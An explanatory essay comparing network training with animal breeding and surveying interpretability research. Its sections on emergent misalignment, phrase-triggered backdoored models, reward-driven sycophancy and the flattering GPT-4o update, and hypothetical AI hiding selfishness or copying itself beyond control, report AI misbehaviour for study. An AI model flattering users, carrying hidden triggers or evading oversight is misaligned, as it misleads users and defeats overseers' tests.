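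A network with two weights gives the same numbers as the breeding example. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, so that the list *g* for each input is the input itself. Take *A* = (1, 0) and *B* = (0.5, 0.87). Each input's overlap with itself is 1, apart from rounding, and their overlap with each other is 0.5. Suppose the output for *A* is 2 too low, the loss is the squared error and the step size is 0.1. Then *β* = 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. The step raises *w*₁ by 0.4 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged. The output for *A* rises by 0.4, and the output for *B*, which was not in the training data, rises by 0.2. The overlaps replace *G*, and (0.4, 0) is again the selection.

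The calculation is exact here only because the output is a simple weighted sum. The earlier network multiplied its input by two weights, *v* = 2 and *w* = 1, so an input of 2 gave an output of 4, and the target was 6. With a step size of 0.01, the formula predicts that one step will raise the output by 0.80, and the actual rise is 0.83. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted rise is 8.0 and the actual rise is 10.6.

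Even with small steps, the overlaps change as the weights do, so a table calculated at the start of training may be useless by the end. Breeders have the same problem because selection also changes *G*. The formula also needs adjusting for weight decay and for training methods that rescale the step separately for each weight. It is most reliable for a short round of fine-tuning that barely changes the weights.

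A breeder has to estimate *G* from many related animals. Anyone with a network's weights can calculate the overlap between two inputs directly, but they have to think of the right pair first.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training language models to write insecure code could change their answers to questions unrelated to programming. They fine-tuned the models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes recommended dangerous acts or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

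On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, and most answers were still harmless. The effect was weak in some other models and stronger than in GPT-4o in others, with rates of up to about 50 per cent in the *Nature* paper. A second language model graded the answers, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement.

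The most informative part of the study is a control in which the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for teaching purposes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the broad change did not appear after this training or after training on secure code. Neither flawed code alone nor further training alone was therefore enough to cause the change. It depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

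Changing the request changes the gradient *g*(*A*) even if the code that follows is identical. The results suggest that the overlap between secretly writing bad code and giving malicious advice is large, and that an honest request makes it much smaller. Betley and colleagues measured the models' answers, not these overlaps, so this is an interpretation of their findings.

It also doesn't explain why the overlap exists. One widely discussed explanation is that a model trained on human writing has learned to represent different kinds of character. Strengthening the representation of someone who doesn't care about harming others would make both insecure code and many other harmful answers more likely. Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this in 2025. They identified an internal feature that was active in text by morally dubious characters, and showed that strengthening it produced harmful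 answers and suppressing it reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as the erosion of earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, since safety training may work partly by suppressing such characters. But if models tended to forget safety training during any fine-tuning, the controls would have shown the effect too. An explanation based on erosion must therefore account for why insecure code erodes safety training and code for teaching doesn't.

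Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. These models then gave the broader harmful answers mainly when the prompt contained that phrase. Anyone who tested such a model without knowing the phrase would have found little wrong with it.

### Traits that travel with a reward

Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, developers instead have the model write several answers to a question, then score each answer and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat these answers as a population under selection. A trait is anything one can score in an answer, such as flattery. A *hitchhiker* is a trait that the reward doesn't target but that becomes more or less common because of how training shifts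 probability among the answers.

Suppose a question comes with a user's guess, and the reward depends only on whether the model's answer is right. One training step makes each right answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong answer 0.8 times as likely.

| Answer | Probability before | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, agrees with the user | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Right, disagrees | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
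| Wrong, agrees with the user | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The probability of agreeing with the user has risen from 0.50 to 0.52, because right answers happened to agree more often than wrong ones. The change of 0.02 equals the covariance between the factor and the trait. Soubki and colleagues show that the general formula is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe evolution:

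change in average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω*Δ*s*)

where *ω* is the factor for each answer, *s* is its trait score and E is the average over all answers before the step. The last term allows for changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for traits of the text itself, since a flattering sentence stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

They first tested the idea in a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. Each answer had its own adjustable number, so the answers did not share weights as they do in a network. The trait therefore spread through its association with quality among the rewarded answers.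 This association alone cannot explain emergent misalignment, because the training examples in that case contained no remarks about enslaving humans.

The researchers next trained a small language model, with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and a hint from a user, and only correct answers earned a reward. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they changed a wrong hint to a different wrong hint and checked whether the model's answer changed with it. After 100 updates, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints hardly affected the models trained with less accurate hints or none.

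Following the hint directly increased the reward rather than merely accompanying it, because a hint that is correct half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess among four options. The model had found a shortcut, much like the X-ray networks that used the hospital as a clue to pneumonia. The paper's opening example has a similar problem. It presents the male widowbird's long tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it, but in the experiment it cites, males whose tails researchers had lengthened with glued feathers mated more successfully.

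The third experiment tracked features inside a model with two billion weights while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Before training, Soubki and colleagues chose five features that were more active in correct answers, five that were less active in them and five that had almost no relation to correctness. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so a feature's activity for a given text could not change. The first five features generally became more active and the second five less active, while the last five ended close to where they started. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of twenty updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving afterwards.

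The predicted and measured changes in the ten reward-related features had a correlation of 0.98 and a regression slope of 1.02, where 1 would be perfect. But the formula could hardly have failed. Calculating *ω* requires the models from both before and after the step, and with the last term fixed at zero, the covariance equals the change in the trait by definition. The match therefore mainly shows that the samples were large enough. Soubki and colleagues are clear about this, and call the equation an "accounting mechanism" for changes that have already happened.

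More usefully, a feature's relation to the reward before training was a fair but imperfect guide to the direction in which it would change. When the researchers trained all the layers, one of the five features linked to correct answers became less active in the first three updates of every run. The texts in which it was active had become more likely, which alone would have raised its average activity by about 0.10, but the network's response to the same texts had weakened by about 0.15.

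A real forecast would need an assumption about how the covariance changes from one step to the next. Soubki and colleagues cite Lande's work as an example of how biologists have made such assumptions, but leave the problem for later research. Their runs were also short, and both models were tiny by current standards. They propose that emergent misalignment could also arise through hitchhiking, but none of their experiments produced it. They repeat the story of the foxes' floppy ears without mentioning the dispute, though their mathematics doesn't depend on the story.

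Their suggested remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait. The breeder did the same by selecting against the second trait with a strength of −0.2. The penalty may also slow progress on the main task, and it only works for a trait that someone has thought to measure.

### The flattering GPT-4o

Such a trait appeared in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

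In an account published in early May, OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

If people give more thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, the new reward partly selected for flattery directly, even though nobody at OpenAI wanted it. In that case, the flattery is more like the arithmetic hints than the white patches on a fox. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery it caused.

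The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. None of the tests it used to decide on the release measured flattery specifically, and OpenAI said it would add tests that did.

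## How far designers of trained systems resemble breeders

OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it. Darwin described a similar problem for breeders when he wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote this passage in *The Selfish Machine?*, which compares AI development with the domestication of animals. They also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2015 that a learned system that didn't do what people wanted would "soon die out", while systems with even a slight edge in serving people would multiply.

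Other people compare training with growing a plant. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that Chris Olah is fond of saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water, the light and perhaps a trellis. In both cases, these choices roughly determine the result, but not its exact structure.

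Training a network resembles both growing a plant and breeding plants. A gardener raises one plant from a seed that already carries the results of a long history of selection, while a breeder changes a line of plants over many generations. A network starts from random weights, so its training has to produce what a plant would have inherited. Breeding is therefore the better comparison for where the mechanism comes from, although growing is closer to what the trainer usually sees, which is one system developing over time.

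In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the language-model researcher Trott says he has used this metaphor but has reservations about it. He thinks it conveys that engineers lack direct control over what they make, but not what they fail to understand. He says nobody can predict with confidence which abilities will come from learning to predict words, or explain why they do, and engineers who know every weight still don't know how the weights produce a particular behaviour. He plans to describe these gaps in understanding literally in future.

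Calling language models "grown" quickly corrects a common assumption. Most people don't know how a toaster oven works but assume that somebody does, and they assume the same of language models. Even specialists can underestimate how much is unknown. A reviewer of one of Trott's papers objected that researchers already know, more or less, how such models work. The metaphor is a useful warning to such people, but it explains nothing and can make the ignorance sound more permanent than it is.

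### Four kinds of maker

| | Hand programmer | Animal breeder | User of a genetic algorithm | Trainer of a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses | Every instruction | The founding animals and which ones mate | The encoding, the fitness test, the mutation rate | The architecture, the data, the loss, the step size |
| Sees | The whole program and the reasons for it | Visible traits, measurements, pedigrees | Every genotype and its score | Every weight, every unit's activity, every output |
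| Can change directly | Any line | The pairings and, recently, single genes | Any symbol in a genotype | Any weight or unit |
| Can predict | What most edits will do | The average change in a measured trait over a few generations | That better-scoring designs will probably appear | That the loss will probably fall |

A trainer can see and change far more than a breeder can, but predicts the result no better, and in some ways less well. Breeders can estimate how much tamer the next generation of foxes will be, while trainers can often expect a lower loss without knowing what the network will be able to do at that loss.

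Breeders and trainers both select on behaviour, such as a fox's reaction to a hand or the result of a game of Go. Dennett expected that self-designing systems would arrive at good rules without representing them anywhere, as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamics. The network trained on modular addition did this with the trigonometric identities for adding angles.

Breeders and designers also score only a stand-in for what they want, and selecting on that score has side effects. Cows bred for high yields became less fertile, and models trained to write insecure code gave harmful advice. Boudry and Friederich give the example of new potato varieties, which have often turned out to be poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene. Plant breeders still bombard genes with radiation and look for useful mutants, because even with modern genetics they often can't tell which change would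 produce the trait they want. On this view, engineers who can't follow how their systems work have returned to an older kind of engineering, based more on trial and error than on theory.

The maker therefore has to study the finished product to learn how it works. Trut and her colleagues measured hormones and transferred embryos between foxes for much the same reason that Thompson clamped cells in his evolved circuit.

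### One step, bred and calculated

The most obvious difference is that a breeder waits for variation, while gradient descent calculates how to change the network. For small changes, though, selective breeding and gradient descent can produce exactly the same step.

The earlier one-weight network had an input of 2 and a target of 6, and its gradient at *w* = 1 was −16. Someone who knew no calculus could breed the network instead of computing a gradient, starting with two equally common variants.

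| | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Loss | 17.64 | 14.44 |
| Relative number of copies | 0.84 | 1.16 |

The losses differ by −3.2 over a difference in weight of 0.2, which is a slope of −16, so the two tests have recovered the gradient. The last row gives each variant one copy, plus or minus a tenth of the amount by which its loss beats or misses the average. The average weight in the next generation is then

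(0.84 × 0.9 + 1.16 × 1.1) / 2 = 1.016

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 also moves the weight from 1 to 1.016. That step size is the strength of selection, 0.1, times the variance of the weight among the variants, 0.01. The variance has the same role here as in Lande's equation for breeding, so without variation there is no response.

After this step the two methods differ. Selection among these variants can never raise the average weight above 1.1, because no variant has a higher weight. To go further, the breeder needs a new mutation, whereas gradient descent can continue to 3.

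A breeder would also need far more tests than backpropagation does to find out how each weight affects a network's score. Testing two variants for each weight of a network with 200,000 weights would take 400,000 tests for a single step. A breeder could vary all the weights at once, but each score would then mix the effects of all the changes, and separating them would take many candidates. Backpropagation calculates how the score changes with every weight in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

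Breeding still works for all-or-nothing changes, such as connecting a wire, where there is no slope to calculate.

### Does training count as selection?

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that gradient training is a form of selection. Biologists often define natural selection by three conditions that Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. A network in training has no offspring and usually no rivals, so it can't meet these conditions.

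Arthur's broader category, *cumulative selection*, requires neither a population nor copying. A system undergoes it if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state tends to last about as long as the states just before it. His main example is a single lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who tried one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to find a given phrase. If each correct letter stays in place once found, the search takes about ten minutes, even when the letters must be found one at a time in a fixed order.

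In a network, the features are the weights. Large errors usually produce large gradients, so a bad set of weights changes quickly and a good one lasts. Each set of weights is similar to the one before because the steps are small. The random variation arises because each step is usually calculated from a random sample of the training data.

Arthur himself raises the obvious objection that the gradient biases these changes. He replies that selective breeding also controls the variation among offspring but still meets Lewontin's conditions. He adds that he includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas.

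This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, but mutations arise whether or not they suit the breeder. Gradient descent computes each change to reduce the loss. It doesn't need random variation, since the one-weight network approached 3 without any.

Weights can also last without the network performing well. When Kumar and colleagues trained the sparse skull network from random weights, it got stuck, and its weights lasted for that reason. Arthur could accept such cases, because his theory is about whatever lasts. But the theory would then explain why the weights stopped changing, not why a network becomes good at its task.

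### Starting with something that works

Belyaev's foxes could already see, feed and rear pups. Forty years of selection changed how they responded to people but did not have to create a working animal. Initial training, by contrast, starts with a network whose output is useless. Fine-tuning is much more like breeding, because the trainer starts with a model that already has many abilities and changes some of them, often affecting others as well.

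The comparison becomes almost literal when people produce new models from old ones. By 2026 the Hugging Face website hosted more than three million models, most of them derived from a few large ones. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to such families of models. Retraining a model on one parent's output corresponds to asexual reproduction, and merging two trained models to sexual reproduction. A person, a company or an automated process chooses which models to merge.

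Suppose each generation learns from a random sample of its parent's output. Something the parent produces rarely may be missing from the sample, and the child then can't learn it. Gilestro shows that a simple version of this process is mathematically the same as genetic drift, the random loss of rare variants in a small population. Adding real data works like immigration. If each generation also gets *m* real examples, and these are a small minority of its training data, diversity settles at about

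2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

of the diversity in the real data. Diversity here means the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds of it, and ten preserve 95 per cent, however large the rest of the sample is.

This average can hide the loss of a rare ability. If an item makes up one in 10,000 real examples, a generation given 10,000 of them has only a 63 per cent chance of receiving that item at least once.

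Trained networks roughly followed the theory. An image generator retrained on its own output went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Including about 10 per cent real data in the training preserved all thirty. This was roughly twice the share needed in the simple model, because the network also exaggerated whatever was already common.

In the nineteenth century Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage until it vanished. In Gilestro's experiments on merging models, training a child model on the average of its parents' outputs had the same effect. Combining the parents so that each kept its strongest contribution avoided this dilution, and language models merged this way did better than every one of their specialised parents. Models that had learned conflicting conventions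 could not be merged successfully, much as separate species can't interbreed.

These results support the comparison between designers and breeders for inheritance, but only partly for the breeder's decisions. Gilestro used only simulations to test the effect of which models are merged with each other, and calls it a hypothesis that the effect applies to real populations of models.

Trainers also have tools that no traditional breeder had. They can copy a network exactly, return it to an earlier state, run it on the same input as often as they like, and change its internal activity. Amodei describes how Anthropic amplified one feature in a Claude model until the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. In another exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault, and several other teams found it, some of them using such tools.

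### Domesticated, wild and feral

The breeding comparison matters most in an argument about whether AI systems will become selfish. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks pointed out that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce creatures that put their own survival first, so Hendrycks expected competition to favour selfish and power-seeking AI systems.

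Boudry and Friederich replied that this argument switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions apply regardless of who or what does the selecting, so they cover spaniels as well as wolves. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which no one chooses. In domestication, people control reproduction and can favour the opposite traits. Breeders have made many dogs docile by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich considered AI systems domesticated because people decided which ones to develop, copy and release.

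They accept that something domesticated can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. The result depends on what the selectors want, so selection alone is no reason to expect selfishness. This is a strong answer to Hendrycks's argument as they present it. They leave aside a different argument, that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so it could arise without natural selection.

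One objection is that an AI system might hide its selfishness if it understood how people were selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to build up selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this, but they don't rule out that deception could cause catastrophes in other ways.

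A trait can escape selection without any intention to hide it. Some models trained on insecure code, for example, gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, so tests without that phrase would miss the trait. A harmful trait can also spread as a by-product of one that people want. Controlling reproduction lets people select against selfishness only if their tests can detect it.

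Boudry and Friederich consider a related worry, that selectors who can't understand a system are effectively blind. They point out that breeders produced docile dogs without knowing anything about DNA. They are right that people can select for behaviour without understanding the mechanism behind it, but that ignorance makes it harder to know how the behaviour will hold up in untested conditions.

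Market competition might also lead to results that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer under competition because passengers and regulators favoured safe airlines. But a market can select for safety only where buyers or regulators can recognise it. A plane crash is obvious to everyone, whereas the users who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than nuclear reactors, so its possible failures are harder to list in advance.

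They agree with Hendrycks about one case, which resembles animals going *feral*, when they escape human control and choose their own mates. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could begin to favour those best at surviving. Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving them to chance.

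### Close and loose fits

Boudry and Friederich discuss three scales on which Daniel Dennett placed cultural change: how top-down the design is, how directed the search is, and how much comprehension is involved. They also separate the source of variation from the choice among variants. A farm breeder, for example, chooses deliberately among variants produced by random mutation.

By this standard, the pictures on Picbreeder fit best, because their mutations were random and people chose among them by eye. Thompson's circuit and Robby's table also arose from random changes, but they were selected by a fixed score, so nobody could notice a promising oddity and follow it up. AlphaEvolve is further from breeding because its language model proposes changes based on what it has learned from existing code. Training a model by rewarding its better answers partly resembles breeding, since the answers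 vary at random and are selected by score, but gradient descent then calculates how to change the weights.

The comparison with breeding only loosely fits the modular addition network, the X-ray networks and a language model's initial training. In each case, training repeatedly adjusted one network by calculated amounts. The comparison wrongly suggests that the finished network was selected from many candidates after the others failed a test.

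Comparing designers to breeders wrongly suggests that a trained system has an animal nature underneath its training. A feral pig has wild ancestors, and its descendants can recover some of their traits. A language model that escaped control would have no wild type to return to. Its behavior would depend on its training and its new surroundings, and the history of pigs would be a poor guide to either.

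## What can be known about a system whose mechanism nobody specified

People who want to understand a trained or evolved system can test its behaviour, take it apart, follow how it developed, or study the process that shaped it. Each method supports different conclusions.

### Tests and dissection

Tests show how a system behaves in cases like the ones tested. They require no theory of the mechanism, and for a task as small as modular addition, they can cover every possible input. For larger tasks, if a system passes all *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, but only for cases drawn in the same way as the trials.

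Dissection can support predictions about cases nobody has tried, because someone who knows the steps a system follows can work out where they will go wrong. Even an incomplete dissection can help. Thompson and Layzell didn't know how their circuit measured a pulse, but they had good reason to think it would not fail after weeks of use.

Researchers can mistake a product of their method for a part of the network. They often look for features by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activity from a few features at a time. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines how far these features depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. The researchers trained several autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and checked which features reappeared. As they increased the training from 10 million tokens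 to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off above zero.

Researchers also extracted features from a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. These features could score well on a standard test of how well their descriptions fit, but they didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the extraction. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a real part of the mechanism, and it helps to check whether the feature turns up again from a different random start.

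### Watching a network learn

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks researchers pay too much attention to the finished model. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay published in The Gradient, she argues that it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis without studying how a system develops. Her example is a bird tricked into feeding a cuckoo chick. Europeans once believed the bird was showing hospitality to an honoured guest, but anyone who knows how the cuckoo's habit evolved can recognise the trick.

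Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* describes image-classifying networks in which some units respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. The networks performed better when researchers prevented these units from forming during training, even though the units look essential. Removing a unit from a finished network can also mislead, because the rest of the network may have come to depend on it in ways mostly unrelated to its apparent role.

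In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues tested a structure of this kind by training BERT, a language model that learns to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads concentrate on grammatically related words. If "nests" is hidden in "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Earlier research had shown that removing these heads did more damage than removing others, but not that a model needs them to learn grammar.

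Throughout training, the researchers measured this *syntactic attention* by guessing from the attention patterns which words were linked, then comparing the guesses with grammatical annotations. They tested the model's grammar with pairs of sentences like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", counting how often it gave the correct one a higher probability. In each of three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and the grammar scores jumped soon afterwards.

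This order suggests that syntactic attention helps with grammar, but a third change could have caused both. To find out, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + *λ* × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive *λ* penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. They compared the models after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Correct grammar pairs | Score on other language tasks |
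|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training reduced the grammar score to 67 per cent, still well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model must have learned some grammar another way. Rewarding it did not improve grammar and made the model much worse at predicting words, which suggests that syntactic attention competes with other useful mechanisms. A brief early penalty slightly lowered the loss, but this advantage faded in longer runs. If the penalty lasted too long, the usual sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened, even after the penalty ended. The final mechanism can therefore depend on a short period early in training.

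This is better evidence than anyone could get from finished models alone. Across models with different random starts, the final amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with ability, so someone who compared only finished models might have concluded that it didn't matter. However, the penalty also discourages the model from using some of the most informative words in a sentence, and part of the damage may come from this loss of information.

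Studying how a network develops requires saved copies from different stages of training, which companies rarely release. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 small language models, using nine new random starts for each of five sizes, and published about 7,000 saved copies. Training usually followed a similar course whatever the random start, but a few runs were outliers. The largest models had 410 million weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the available models are also not a representative sample of possible ones, because people trained them for particular research or commercial purposes.

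Researchers may also stop watching too early. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

### Understanding the recipe

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that, at least for now, people understand a network best through its architecture, loss and learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in comparable detail how it tells a cat from a dog.

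Their argument depends on the premise that people can understand something only if they can describe it compactly. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter.

Ordinary knowledge is hard to compress. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies these facts. A network that uses such facts has to store them, so its weights will be complicated if its subject is, even though the learning rule stays short. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed networks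 were not understandable.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a complete description of a large network in a few pages. But an explanation can leave out most of the facts a system stores. Someone can know how to look up a word in a dictionary without memorising the definitions, and a researcher might find out how a network retrieves facts without listing them all. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that people may one day find a language for describing trained networks compactly.

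Knowing the recipe helps people build and alter networks, which is the main advantage claimed for it, but it is less useful for predicting a particular failure. Before 2022, someone who knew how KataGo learned could have expected it to have some undiscovered weakness in positions that self-play rarely reached, but could not have predicted that the weakness would involve rings of stones. The natural guess that KataGo's architecture caused the weakness would also have been wrong, since a transformer had it too.

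Knowing the recipe would have helped more with the X-ray networks. Pneumonia rates differed so much between the hospitals that a designer who checked the training data would have had reason to expect the network to use the hospital as a clue. A designer who knows the shaping process can predict a particular failure when its cause is visible in the data or the score. Otherwise, that knowledge mainly helps the designer decide what to test.

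### Kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a computation *epistemically opaque* if people, as limited reasoners, cannot know all the steps that matter to its result. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) point out that it is often unclear which steps matter. If every calculation matters, a large weather simulation is opaque even when its programmers understand the physics and the code.

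A shorter description can help when a system performs too many steps for anyone to follow. For example, people can follow the formula that nearly reproduces the modular addition network's answers, even though nobody can follow every multiplication in the network.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) separates three things a person might want to know: the algorithm, how code carries it out, and what happens when that code runs on particular hardware with particular data. Thompson knew every bit of his circuit's configuration, but whether it worked also depended on the chip and its temperature, which are facts about a particular run. The developers of a trained network know the software that does the multiplications, but usually not the algorithm that the weights carry out.

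Stein and Raidl add *learning opacity*, which is not understanding how the weights change during training. They distinguish it from *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing what real-world patterns the finished network uses. A designer can record every weight at every step and still not understand why training went as it did.

They attribute this partly to feedback, because each weight's change depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Small differences can also grow. For example, if we repeatedly replace a number *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*), starting from 0.51 gives 0.530 after ten rounds, but starting from 0.52 gives 0.996. Although the rule is simple, hardly anyone could guess either result without doing the arithmetic.

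Training can be similarly sensitive. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which drawing the random starting weights from a different range changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points, or determined whether training worked at all. In another experiment, an invisible change to one training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. That change was an attack calculated to have this effect, so its importance could be detected mathematically, though not by eye. Small changes to training data may not usually have such large effects.

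Each source of knowledge reduces different kinds of opacity.

| Source | What it helps people understand | What may remain opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour | Which outputs to expect in similar cases | The algorithm and how it arose |
| Dissection | The algorithm, how the weights carry it out, and sometimes a single run | Why training produced this algorithm |
| History | When a mechanism arose and what it depended on | The parts nobody measured |
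| The shaping process | General tendencies of training | The mechanism of a particular network |

Tests do little to reduce opacity in any of these senses, but they can show whether an opaque system is good enough for a particular use.

### How far explanation can go

Attempts to explain trained networks assume that the networks contain something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the *principle of explanatory optimism*. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools to help them.

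Some standards require an explanation to match a network's steps as well as its output. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by 1 and then by 6. "Multiply by 6" predicts the output of both, but "double, then triple" describes the steps of only the first. How closely an explanation should match the network depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

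The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*, which affect a network's behaviour but which people could never understand. An unfamiliar concept isn't alien if people could learn it with effort. The modular addition network used waves, which are familiar mathematics, but another network might use a regularity that people can't learn to recognise.

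Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the argument for their principle to future work. They also have not yet defined the class of systems it covers, so nobody can test the strong form properly. The weak form is more useful as a working assumption because partial successes can support it. A long series of failures would count against it, but researchers could always blame their tools instead of the network.

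Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's conclusion from the evolved robot is about people without aids, so it need not contradict explanatory optimism, which allows aids.

Simon and colleagues expect a different kind of explanation, a "learning mechanics" that predicts average properties of networks and their training, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. As evidence, they cite simplified networks whose training people can solve exactly, laws relating a network's performance to its size and data, and patterns that recur in many kinds of network. They say the theory should not try to describe everything.

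Lillicrap and Kording had already objected to a similar comparison between gases and brains. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime of learning. This is a strong objection to the idea that a few averages could explain how one particular network recognises a face, but a much weaker one to a theory that predicts only how fast the loss will fall. Even if such a theory succeeded completely, a Go programmer might not learn about rings from it.

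Simon and colleagues expect their theory, learning mechanics, and the study of mechanisms inside networks to help each other. They compare the theory to physics and the study of mechanisms to biology, and do not expect the first to replace the second. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the study of mechanisms as currently "pre-paradigmatic", with many interesting results but little agreement on an overall framework. Researchers still have to work out how people can best interact with a model's internals and how technical findings can help governments regulate AI.

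Stein and Raidl are more pessimistic. They argue that some opacity may be irreducible, because training could not work as it does without feedback or sensitivity to its data. They suggest that it may be a "pipe dream" to reduce opacity except by designing interpretable methods from the outset.

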